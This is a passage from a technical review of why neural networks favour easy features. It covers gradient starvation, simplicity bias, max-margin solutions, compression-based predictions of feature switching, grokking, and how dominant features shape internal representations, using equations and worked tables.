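Part of this gap is due to frequency alone, because a feature that appears in a tenth of the examples gets updates a tenth as often. The common feature widens the gap by ending training before the rarer one has caught up.

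The same researchers brightened all the dog pictures in a dataset of cats and dogs and darkened all the cat pictures. A standard deep network classified every modified test picture correctly but only 43.2% of the original ones, which is worse than guessing. They conclude that brightness starved the other features. The result shows that the network used little besides brightness, but it doesn't establish that starvation was the cause, because brightness is also large and linear in the pixels and they did not measure the gradients.

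A small change in the data can determine whether starvation occurs. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, even though its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, other optimisers, other architectures and several common forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

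Their theory covers very wide networks, whose behaviour the neural tangent kernel describes. It splits the network's output into orthogonal directions, which they treat as features, each with a strength $s_j$. Training includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters with coefficient $\lambda$. At the end of training, the network's response to feature $j$ is

$$z_j^* = \frac{s_j^2}{\lambda}\sum_i u_{ij}\,\alpha_i^*$$

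where $u_{ij}$ is how much of feature $j$ example $i$ contains, and $\alpha_i^*$ is the example's weight, the same $1/(1+e^{m_i})$ as before. Strengthening feature 1 raises the margins of the examples that contain it, which lowers their weights. If those examples also contain feature 2, the sum for feature 2 shrinks. Pezeshki and colleagues prove this for two slightly overlapping features of unequal strength: making the stronger one stronger still reduces the final response to the weaker one. The theorem therefore concerns where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. They add that starvation can be useful, because if the dominant feature also holds in the test data, ignoring the weaker ones prevents overfitting.

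Fewer studies measure the gradients directly than analyze them in theory. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) reports measurements from networks that combine several kinds of input. Under a shared loss, the dominant kind of input quickly removed most of the error, and the gradient reaching the part that processed images faded early. An auxiliary training signal that isolated the gradients kept that part learning.

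The term has also spread to cases that may not involve interference. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) uses it for transformers that learn grammar before meaning. The paper approximates the loss near a minimum as a bowl that is steep in the directions for syntax and shallow in those for semantics, so most of the gradient points along the steep directions. In such a bowl, however, progress along one of these directions does not affect progress along another. Meaning would then be learned late because its own signal is weak, as in the ordering found by Saxe and colleagues.

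### Networks that ignore the harder feature completely

Starvation could leave a network using the harder feature a little less than it should, or not at all. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found that networks did not use the harder features at all in several artificial datasets. They define a feature's simplicity as the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. For their simplest feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one straight piece is enough. The harder features are slabs, in which bands of positive and negative examples alternate, so a feature with five bands needs four straight pieces.

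One dataset had 50 coordinates, one simple and 49 five-band slabs, and each alone was enough to classify every example correctly. To find out which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers randomised one set at a time, replacing its values with those of another randomly chosen example. When they randomised the simple coordinate, the network's ability to rank positive examples above negative ones fell to chance. When they randomised all 49 slabs together, the ranking stayed perfect and the network's confidence hardly changed. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a network with 2,000 hidden units trained on data with 249 slabs. Networks trained without the simple coordinate reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

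The researchers repeated the test with images. Each image had a handwritten digit from MNIST placed above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers, including ResNet50, reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Swapping the photographs had no effect, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Digits on a plain black background also have much stronger contrast than photographs, so this experiment doesn't separate simplicity from the other properties that make a feature easy to extract.

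The networks still relied on the simple coordinate when doing so lowered their accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset, the simple coordinate was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so using it alone could give at most 95% accuracy, while using the seven-band slabs could give 100%. Networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data and fell to chance when the simple coordinate was randomised. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had apparently memorised most of the ambiguous examples.

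Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The data contain one simple coordinate, one three-band slab and many noise coordinates. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights on the simple coordinate are larger than those on the slab by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. In the slab, one class lies at 0 and the other at both −1 and 1. The two outer values cancel out in any weighted sum, so the slab provides almost no signal while the network's weights are still small. The proof uses hinge loss, which is exactly zero once an example has a margin of 1, so an example that reaches this margin through the simple coordinate contributes nothing more to learning the slab.

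In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) extend the theory from these datasets, which were built to contain one very simple feature, to a much wider range of datasets whose features are independent of each other within each class. Only one feature separates the classes with a single threshold. They prove that an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, if its training converges and some technical conditions hold, ends up depending on that feature alone, no matter how many others could also classify the data perfectly.

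The proof relies on an earlier result that such training ends at the maximum-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given size of the weights. Shah and colleagues had expected a large-margin network to use all the features, because its boundary would then lie further from the examples. They were measuring margin as distance in the input, which favours using many features, whereas the proof uses output per unit of weight, which can favour using only the simplest.

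Morwani and colleagues tested real images by passing them through a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, which turned each image into 2,048 numbers. They trained only a small network with one hidden layer on those numbers, then looked for a few directions in the 2,048-dimensional space that determined its answers. Then they mixed pairs of images, taking the components along those directions from one image and everything else from the other.

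| Dataset | Directions kept | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with everything else swapped | Accuracy with the kept directions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Imagenette (10 classes of photographs) | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Digits with cars and trucks | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

Three directions out of 2,048 were almost enough to reproduce the network's accuracy on Waterbirds. A second network, trained on the data with those directions removed, still reached high accuracy, so the first had left useful information unused. This doesn't show that the first network relied on a shortcut, because the three directions may well have combined information about the bird and the background, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

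### Shortcuts in linear networks

Lim and colleagues find that shortcuts can dominate linear networks too, even though Hermann and colleagues prove that linear networks have no bias towards the more available feature.

Lim and colleagues model the training data as clusters. Waterbirds on water, for example, form a large cluster, and waterbirds on land form a small one. Cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the examples, which scatter around a mean $\mu_k$. In a linear network, the eigenfunctions of the kernel are weighted sums of the input, and those that point towards large clusters have the largest eigenvalues. With squared error, the remaining error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, so the network learns the direction of the large cluster first. Maps of a small convolutional network suggested that something similar happens in nonlinear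 networks. On Waterbirds, the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues responded mostly to the background.

The large cluster also keeps more influence after training has finished. If the cluster means are at right angles to each other, the size of the final weight in the direction of cluster $k$ is

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{V + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

where $V$ is the average variance within the clusters. Take two clusters with means of length 1, one containing 45% of the examples and the other 5%. With a variance of 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. With a variance of 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. As the variance approaches zero, both approach 1 and the size of the cluster stops mattering.

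This is consistent with the theorem of Hermann and colleagues, which concerns the size of a feature in the input, not the number of examples that share it. The imbalance found by Lim and colleagues also nearly disappears under the theorem's assumption of very little variance within classes. The weights above are those of the linear function that best fits the data, so they do not measure excess reliance. A linear network with these weights minimises its loss but still does badly on the small cluster.

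Lim and colleagues note that a longer mean raises the eigenvalue, so the network learns that direction sooner, but it can also lower the final weight. The direction learned first therefore does not necessarily have the most influence at the end.

### The preference for large margins

Gradient starvation explains shortcut learning by what happens during training. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain it by the solution that training approaches. They ask why a network would still use the background when the bird alone could bring the loss to zero.

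Their example is a linear model with the input

$$x = [\,Bz,\; y,\; \delta\,]$$

The first number in each input is $Bz$, where $B = 10$ and $z$ is a shortcut that agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. The second is the label itself, a perfect core feature, and the rest, $\delta$, is random noise. With 1,000 training examples and 300 numbers per input, the model classified all the training data correctly, and its training loss fell to around $10^{-9}$. After 50,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy was still below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The low training loss makes it unlikely that training had simply got stuck.

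Once a model classifies every training example correctly, training can lower the cross-entropy further just by making the weights larger. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient, and the model gradually approaches the maximum-margin classifier. For a linear model, this classifier has the smallest weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

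A model that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 on it, so its norm is 1. The shortcut is ten times as large and needs a weight of only 0.1, but a model that relies on it alone gets the exceptions wrong, where shortcut and label disagree. The model can correct each exception by memorising its noise. With 10 exceptions and 1,000 noise inputs, raising the margin of every exception from −1 to 1 requires noise weights with a norm of about 0.2. The total norm is then about 0.22, far below the core-feature model's norm of 1. Random overlap between the noise of different examples raises the total somewhat, but not enough to reach 1.

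Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the exceptions are few enough, the noise has enough dimensions and $B$ is large enough. Accuracy on new exceptions is then no better than chance. This can happen even with more training examples than parameters. In this account, memorisation lets the classifier fit the training exceptions while still relying on the shortcut. Memorisation can also occur without a shortcut, since *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) notes that networks fit noise in data that has none.

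The size of a feature therefore matters in this linear model, unlike in the theorem of Hermann and colleagues. Their inputs contain two features and no additional noise, so a linear model can't memorise the exceptions. Their result that linear networks are unbiased probably doesn't extend to data with many irrelevant inputs, which includes most real data.

Puli and colleagues criticise both rival explanations. A bias towards simple functions cannot explain their example, because the shortcut and the core feature are equally linear. This explanation also covers early training, but not why the network fails to learn the better feature later. They also show that their example violates an assumption of Pezeshki and colleagues' theory of gradient starvation.

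They also tested their account by changing the loss so that it no longer rewards ever larger margins. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% with ordinary cross-entropy to between 75.9% and 80.5% with four modified losses. This supports the idea that large margins do harm, but it doesn't rule out starvation, which also predicts an improvement because keeping margins small keeps the weight of each example from falling towards zero. One of the four losses is spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues had derived from their theory of starvation.

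Lim and colleagues argue that large margins can't be the only cause. They prove that as the penalty on the size of a linear network's output grows, the decision boundary approaches the one produced by squared error, which still favours the larger clusters. A small ReLU network trained on points in a plane behaved the same way.

### Present but unused

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, give reasons to doubt the strongest versions of the starvation account, which hold that the network never discovers the harder feature. They trained two-layer networks on strings of bits. The label was the parity of one group of bits, which was the core feature, and the parity of a smaller group was the shortcut. They supplied fresh examples throughout training, so the networks had nothing to memorise, and recorded how long the networks took to learn the core feature.

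Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature delayed it substantially. The strength of the correlation between shortcut and label had little effect up to a threshold, beyond which training time rose steeply. The networks always learned the core feature perfectly eventually, even when shortcut and label agreed in 99% of the examples.

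The networks' hidden units split into two groups. Almost all the units that first responded to the shortcut bits continued to do so even after the network had learned the core feature, while others gradually came to respond to the core bits. When the researchers replaced parity with staircase functions, in which each step builds on the one before, the networks learned the shortcut and the core feature at the same time rather than in two distinct phases.

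To check whether a network has learned a feature, Qiu and colleagues retrained only its last layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. If the network then classifies by the core feature, the earlier layers must already have computed it. Earlier studies they cite had found that ordinarily trained networks do compute the core feature, provided that the shortcut did not match the label perfectly. A network can therefore misclassify a waterbird in a forest even though its hidden layers distinguish waterbirds from landbirds.

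The randomisation tests of Shah and colleagues show that the output does not depend on the slabs, but the hidden layers may still contain information about them. In the experiments of Morwani and colleagues, the unused information was certainly present, because the pretrained ResNet50 had supplied it before the small network was trained.

Starvation could still explain why the output ignores such a feature. The same factor $1/(1+e^{m})$ scales the gradients of the last layer's weights and all the others, so the connection from a core feature to the output can grow slowly even when the network already represents the feature. The objection is also weaker when the shortcut is perfect, as with the brightened dogs or the digits above cars and trucks, because those datasets contain no exceptions to maintain the training signal for the harder feature.

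## How the amount of data decides between the easy and the harder feature

A network can memorise a few exceptions to a shortcut, but a larger dataset contains more of them, so a network that relies on the shortcut has more to memorise. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use this in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* to predict when a network will switch from an easy feature to a harder one.

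### The crossover point

They treat learning as compression and, like Voita and Titov, count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the inputs. Here the message contains a rule that predicts the labels, plus whatever the receiver needs to correct the rule's predictions. For $N$ examples, its length in bits is

$$J(p) = L(p) + N\,c(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the description of rule $p$, and $c(p)$ is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the rule gives to the correct label. If the labels are partly random, even the best rule needs some bits per label, and anything above that minimum is excess. The theory predicts that a trained network will use the rule with the shortest total message.

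An easy rule has a short description but needs more bits per label. The harder rule overtakes it at

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{hard}} - L_{\text{easy}}}{c_{\text{easy}} - c_{\text{hard}}}$$

If the harder rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the easy rule but saves 0.05 bits per example, it gives a shorter total description only after 20,000 examples. After 10,000 examples it has saved only 500 bits, so the easy rule still gives the shorter total description.

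For Waterbirds, encoding the labels using the best predictions from the background alone takes about 0.24 bits per label, or 1,170 bits for all 4,795 training images. A perfect bird recogniser would need no bits for the labels, so it would be preferred only if its own description were less than 1,170 bits longer than that of the background rule. That is very little for recognising birds from scratch. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the extra length needed, because the network already contains part of the description. Consistent with this, Lim and colleagues found that a network pretrained on ImageNet told dogs from cats without relying on brightness.

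If the shortcut always works on the training data, learning the harder rule doesn't reduce the loss any further, so more data of the same kind can't make the network switch to it. This may be why ten times as much data or training did not help facts carry over between languages.

### When more data makes things worse

The core feature is not always the most informative one. Suppose a dataset of X-rays comes from several hospitals, and faint details of each scan reveal which one. A network that learned all these details could combine them with what is typical of each hospital and predict the training labels better than from the lungs alone. It would then fail at a new hospital. Such a rule has a long description, so it pays off only with a lot of data. With made-up numbers:

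| Rule | Description (bits) | Bits per label | Total for 10,000 examples | Total for 100,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 500 | 0.35 | 4,000 | 35,500 | 350,500 |
| Core feature | 1,500 | 0.30 | 4,500 | 31,500 | 301,500 |
| All cues | 31,500 | 0.20 | 33,500 | 51,500 | 231,500 |

The core feature wins between 20,000 and 300,000 examples. Limiting the data can therefore protect against complex cues, as Marty and colleagues point out. But there may be no such range. If the rule that uses all cues took only 2,000 bits to describe, it would overtake the shortcut at 10,000 examples, and the core feature would never win.

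### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested both kinds of switch on images of handwritten digits. The task is to decide whether a digit is below 5. Each image belongs to one of two environments. In the first, low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the second the colours are reversed. Colour alone gives the right answer 75% of the time if a quarter of the images belong to the second environment, but only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, if half do.

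In some versions of the data, the last column of pixels also contains a watermark, which is one of $K$ random patterns that occur only in the image's environment. A network that has memorised all $2K$ patterns can identify the environment from the watermark, and therefore what the colour means.

The first experiment had no watermarks. The shape of the digit always determined the label, and colour predicted it correctly 75% of the time. In the second experiment, the environments were equally common, $K$ was 50, and the researchers flipped 15% of the labels before colouring the digits. Shape could then predict at most 85% of the labels correctly, while watermark and colour together could predict all of them.

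To estimate the length of each rule's description, the researchers trained networks on data in which only the feature in question still predicted the label. They used the online code, the same method that Voita and Titov applied to probes, and subtracted the loss that remained once the network had finished learning:

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i) - \log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

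Here $p_i$ is the network trained on the examples before example $i$, and $p_N$ is the final network. If a network needs 0.5 extra bits per label for the first 2,000 examples and none after that, its description length is 1,000 bits. So a simple rule is one that a network learns from few examples. The researchers also included partly learned rules, such as one that recognises only rough shapes. They estimated $c(p)$ from the loss on new images in which all the features kept their usual correlations.

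They then trained small networks with two hidden layers on the ordinary images, using datasets of many sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images, as Shah and colleagues had done.

In the first experiment, the networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had many. In the second, they relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and on the watermark at larger ones. Each switch took fewer examples when the feature used before it was less reliable, and the second switch took more examples when the set of watermarks was larger. Across all settings, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at the switch had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, but the theory predicts a sudden change because it leaves out rules that mix the competing features.

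This is good evidence for the theory, although the predictions are not independent of how networks learn, because they rely on estimates from the learning curves of networks trained on one feature at a time. The experiment shows that these curves predict which feature a network will use when several are available, but only for small networks and very simple images.

### Using both features

A network can sometimes use both the easy and the harder feature. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) paired handwritten digits with photographs, much as Shah and colleagues had done, but made the digit only partly informative. The label was the object in the photograph. Photographs of cars and cats came with the digit 1, and those of dogs and trucks with the digit 2. Du trained a ResNet-18 on 5,000 examples of each class and tested it on every combination of digit and photograph.

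The network was right only 49.2% of the time. It used the digit to narrow the answer to two labels and the photograph to choose between them. When the digit was 1, it answered "car" or "cat" in 99.7% of cases, and it called 99% of the dogs cats. It still distinguished animals from vehicles with 96.8% accuracy, close to the 98.3% of a network trained on photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the photograph when the digit alone determined the label. In Du's data, the digit leaves two equally likely labels, so encoding the label from the digit alone takes one extra bit per example, which makes the photograph worth using. The digit also makes the photograph easier to use, because telling a car from a cat is easier than telling a dog from a cat. A rule that combines the digit and the photograph makes no errors in training, so according to the compression theory, more data of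 this kind would not make the network stop using the digit.

The digit works partly as a selector, like the background in a network that has separate bird recognisers for forests and lakes. The network also seems to have learned less about the differences it didn't need. After Du retrained the network's last layer on data in which the digit and photograph were not linked, its accuracy rose to 68.1%, compared with 87.8% for the network trained on photographs alone.

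Du found the same pattern with three levels: a white patch in one corner, then a digit, then a photograph. The datasets are artificial and have very strict pairings, and Du expects the pattern to be harder to see in practice. It was already less clear when the easy feature was a type of image corruption, such as blur or fog.

### The order of learning

The compression theory assumes that training ends at the rule with the shortest total message. But gradient descent only lowers the loss step by step, and the theory has no variable for time. It also leaves out interference between features, since it measures the message length for each one separately.

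Qiu and colleagues calculate how much a shortcut slows learning of the core feature in an idealised case. Let $q$ be the share of training examples in which the shortcut disagrees with the label. Once part of the network uses the shortcut as well as possible, the gradient for the core feature falls to $4q(1-q)$ times what it would be if the shortcut and the label were uncorrelated. For $q = 0.05$ that is 19%, and for $q = 0.01$ it is 4%. In their experiments, slower learning of the core feature also led to worse results when data were limited.

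*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a shortcut can interfere with learning a harder feature and so raise the amount of data needed. The input is a string of $d$ bits. The label is the XOR of the first two bits, meaning whether they differ, and the third bit is the shortcut. The network's XOR weights grow unhindered at first, but the shortcut weights have a large head start. The shortcut then produces large margins, which suppress further growth of the XOR weights. If the shortcut fails on a small enough share of examples (well below $1/\log d$), the network still follows it after seeing enough examples to have learned XOR had there been no shortcut. Its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and 0% on those where it fails.

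With a larger share of exceptions, XOR overtook the shortcut in simulations, though the network did not forget the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the time this takes for a single idealised unit that has already learned the shortcut:

$$\tau^* = \frac{\ln(\sqrt{\gamma}/w_0)}{2q(1-q)\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

Here $w_0$ is the initial size of the XOR weights, and $\tau^*$ is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. Every step uses fresh examples, so this time also measures the amount of data. The table compares it with the crossover point from the compression theory, for a core feature that predicts the label perfectly:

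| Share of exceptions | Examples needed if the core rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe | $\tau^*$ for $w_0 = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,100 | 18 |
| 1% | 12,400 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 87,700 | 571 |

Both requirements grow at similar rates as exceptions become rarer, although their units differ. Ignoring the order of learning may therefore affect the exact number of examples more than it affects how the crossover depends on the share of exceptions.

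The training procedure also affects which feature a network relies on. In Li and colleagues' experiments on coloured digits, networks learned colour first and later relied mainly on shape. Random noise in the images increased their reliance on colour, and smaller batches reduced it. The compression theory can allow for such effects because a rule's description length depends on how the network learns, but researchers would have to estimate these lengths again for each procedure.

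### Whether longer training is enough

Researchers train a network repeatedly on a fixed dataset to separate the effect of longer training from that of more data. Sometimes the network reaches perfect training accuracy early but becomes accurate on new examples only much later, which is known as grokking.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain the effect of dataset size as a competition between memorising the examples and computing the general rule. The network learns to memorise first. Weight decay then favours whichever solution needs smaller parameters to give equally confident answers. Memorising needs larger parameters as the dataset grows, but the general rule does not. Above a critical dataset size, the general rule therefore needs smaller parameters than memorising, and longer training can switch the network to it.

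Below that size, the switch should go the other way, and Varma and colleagues found that it did. They trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113 until they were perfectly accurate on new sums, then continued training on only part of the data. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The critical size was the same for different strengths of weight decay. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 networks trained from scratch ended with middling accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete, because grokking can also occur without weight decay.

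A similar threshold seems likely for shortcut features. Using a shortcut differs from memorising whole examples, but it also requires the network to memorise the exceptions.

The threshold also depends on how hard the rule is to compute from the input. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers to halve even numbers and to replace each odd number $n$ with $3n+1$, with the numbers written in different bases. In base 6, the carry from each digit depends only on that digit, while in base 8 it can depend on a long chain of earlier digits. The transformers needed about 400 different training numbers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6, and about 6,000 in base 8. With enough different numbers, they became accurate on new ones at about the same time as they fitted the training set. With fewer numbers, accuracy rose slowly, and some transformers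 never reached 90% in 30,000 steps, although they had all fitted their training data within 1,500.

Longer training can sometimes make a network switch from the easy rule to the harder one even when the easy rule makes no errors in training. For example, moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the auxiliary of the main clause both turn "The dog can bark" into "Can the dog bark?", and only more complex sentences distinguish the two rules. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) describes transformers that adopt the rule based on sentence structure long after their accuracy on ordinary test data has stopped improving. In the compression theory, a rule that saves no bits per label is preferred only if its description is shorter. The structural rule may be shorter but slower to learn, as Varma and colleagues propose for general rules in arithmetic. Whether the switch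 happens differs between training runs, and *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) links these differences to characteristics of the training data, including their diversity.

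## Why easy features take up most of a model's internal representation

A network can learn an easy feature and a harder one, use both correctly every time, and still encode the easy one far more strongly. Most of the variation in its representations then comes from the easy feature, so inputs that differ in that feature have representations that are far apart even if the inputs mean the same thing.

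### When either feature would do

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of single objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. They measured how well linear probes could recover each feature from the upper layers of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and AlexNet, before and after training. Even with random weights, the upper layers contained usable information about all three features. Colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture.

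In one experiment, two features each predicted the label perfectly. For example, if each shape always had its own colour, a network could classify by either. After training, probes recovered colour much better than shape, and shape much better than texture, the same order as before training. In some layers of AlexNet, probes recovered the less recoverable feature of the pair less accurately than they had before training. Gradient starvation can explain why a network fails to develop a harder feature, but it doesn't by itself explain why that feature gets weaker during training.

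The same researchers also trained small networks on lists of 32 binary values. Half of the values contained an easy, linear feature and the other half a hard one that required XOR. The networks preferred the easy feature even when it agreed with the label in only 80% of the examples and the hard one agreed in 90%. There were only 256 training examples, and the compression theory predicts that a small dataset favours the easy feature. Probes recovered the hard feature reliably only from networks that used it, and nonlinear probes did little better. The easy feature could be recovered fairly well even when it had no connection to the label.

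In these experiments, both features predicted the same label, so a network may have represented one of them weakly simply because it didn't need it.

### When the network needs both features

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. The input was again a list of binary values (32 according to the main text, 64 according to the appendix). The easy feature was the value of one input, $A$. The hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd:

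$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The remaining inputs were noise. In the main experiments, the easy value appeared in four inputs to match the number used for the hard feature, but a single copy gave similar results. The network had four hidden layers and trained on 4,096 examples. It learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, and eventually reached perfect accuracy on new inputs for both.

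The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. Let $\phi(x_i)$ be the representation of input $x_i$, with the average representation subtracted. They fitted a linear regression that predicts this representation from the feature's value alone. If $W_f$ contains the regression weights, the variance explained is

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|\phi(x_i) - W_f f(x_i)\|^2}{\sum_i \|\phi(x_i)\|^2}$$

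The variance explained by a feature measures how much the representation changes when the feature changes. A probe instead predicts the feature from the representation, and here it could recover both features almost perfectly.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Yet the two play the same role at this point in the network, which only has to produce one yes-or-no answer for each.

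The variance due to the easy feature also kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew most while accuracy on the hard feature was rising fastest. The units that ended up carrying the most information about the hard feature had mostly responded to the easy one at first, and their response to the easy one grew too. Lampinen and colleagues describe this as a cooperative pressure but don't explain where it comes from.

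The researchers plotted the representations along their top two principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the representations vary most. The plot showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature made no visible difference and appeared only in the third component. Each extra easy feature the network had to output moved the hard feature one component later. With only the top two components, the network still got every easy answer right but fell to chance on the hard feature. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature.

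### Why the hard feature takes up less

One reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first. In deep linear networks, the order of learning also depends on the strength of each pattern in the data. To test the effect of order, Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature until it had mastered it before adding the easy one. This narrowed the gap between the two features, but the easy one soon overtook the hard one and still explained much more of the variance in the network's representation.

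The other reason is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For XOR, one hidden unit might detect "X but not Y" and another "Y but not X", and the output would add the two. Each unit's only role is to help compute XOR, yet the value of XOR explains only a third of the unit's variance, because the unit is always off when XOR is false but on only half the time when XOR is true. The regression therefore fails to account for most of the activity that goes into computing the hard feature.

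Regressing on every possible combination of the four inputs, instead of on the hard feature alone, corrected for this. A large gap remained when both features were trained together, but it disappeared when the hard feature was trained first, and in some cases the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more variance. The two causes together seem to explain the gap, at least in this small network. The correction only works if researchers already know which inputs the hard feature depends on, and in a language model they usually don't.

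How often a feature occurs also matters. Features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because if two groups are a fixed distance apart, a 10/90 split produces only 36% as much variance as an even split.

### Transformers and image models

The pattern partly holds in transformers. Lampinen and colleagues trained encoder-decoder transformers, which encode the whole input and then produce their answers one at a time. The models had to output eight features of a string of letters, such as whether a group of letters matched a target exactly. In the last layer before the output, simpler features explained more variance, and so did features that the model output earlier. In the encoder, no feature explained much variance, and features that involved more letters tended to explain more.

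With strings of nested brackets, the simplest feature, the type of the first bracket, explained the most variance just before the output, but the maximum depth of nesting explained the most in the encoder. With English sentences, features with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject, explained more variance near the output than features with two values, such as singular or plural. This could reduce the share of variance that language explains in a bilingual model, because language has two values and a birthplace has many.

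In image models, the feature represented most strongly depended on the architecture. In ordinary convolutional networks it was colour, as expected. ResNets, which also have connections that let information bypass layers, represented shape most strongly, even though they learned colour first. When the researchers added two irrelevant objects to each image and asked only yes-or-no questions, ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. Bypass connections made no such difference in fully connected networks.

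The training method can also reverse the result. Dropout randomly switches off units during training. With moderate dropout and the Adam optimiser, fully connected networks ended up representing the hard feature slightly more strongly, although the easy one had dominated until late in training. Transformers trained with dropout still represented the easy feature more strongly. A feature's ease is therefore a reasonable guide to how strongly a network will represent it, but researchers need to check this for each kind of network.

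### How a dominant feature produces clusters

Suppose a bilingual model represents each sentence about a person's birthplace with two numbers, after subtracting the average. The first is +3 for Greek and −3 for English. The second is +1 if the person was born in Athens and −1 if the person was born in Patras. If all four combinations are equally common, language has a variance of 9 and birthplace has a variance of 1, so language explains 90% of the total variance. This ratio is close to the one in the network with binary inputs.

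Researchers often compare representations by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two representations point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The table compares the Greek sentence about Athens, at (3, 1), with the other three:

| Sentence | Representation | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek, Patras | (3, −1) | 2 | 0.8 |
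| English, Athens | (−3, 1) | 6 | −0.8 |
| English, Patras | (−3, −1) | 6.3 | −1 |

The original Greek sentence is much closer to a Greek sentence with a different meaning than to its own English translation. In this example, if language explains a share $p$ of the variance, the similarity is $2p-1$ between sentences that state different facts in the same language, and $1-2p$ between sentences that state the same fact in different languages. Sentences cluster by language if $p$ is above one half and by fact if it is below.

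These distances affect what the model learns next. Suppose an output unit computes a weighted sum of the two numbers, and a gradient step raises its output for the Greek sentence about Athens. The step changes the weights in proportion to that sentence's representation, (3, 1), so the output for any other sentence changes in proportion to the dot product of its representation with (3, 1). This is +8 for the Greek sentence about Patras and −8 for the English sentence about Athens. The step therefore raises the output for the Patras sentence and lowers it for the English translation, when it should do the opposite.

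This doesn't have to last. If the unit also learns to give a low output for the Greek sentence about Patras, the second step changes the weights by −(3, −1). The two changes add up to (0, 2), which leaves no weight on language. The unit's output is then correct in English too. Clusters by language can therefore make it harder for knowledge to transfer between languages, but they don't always prevent it.

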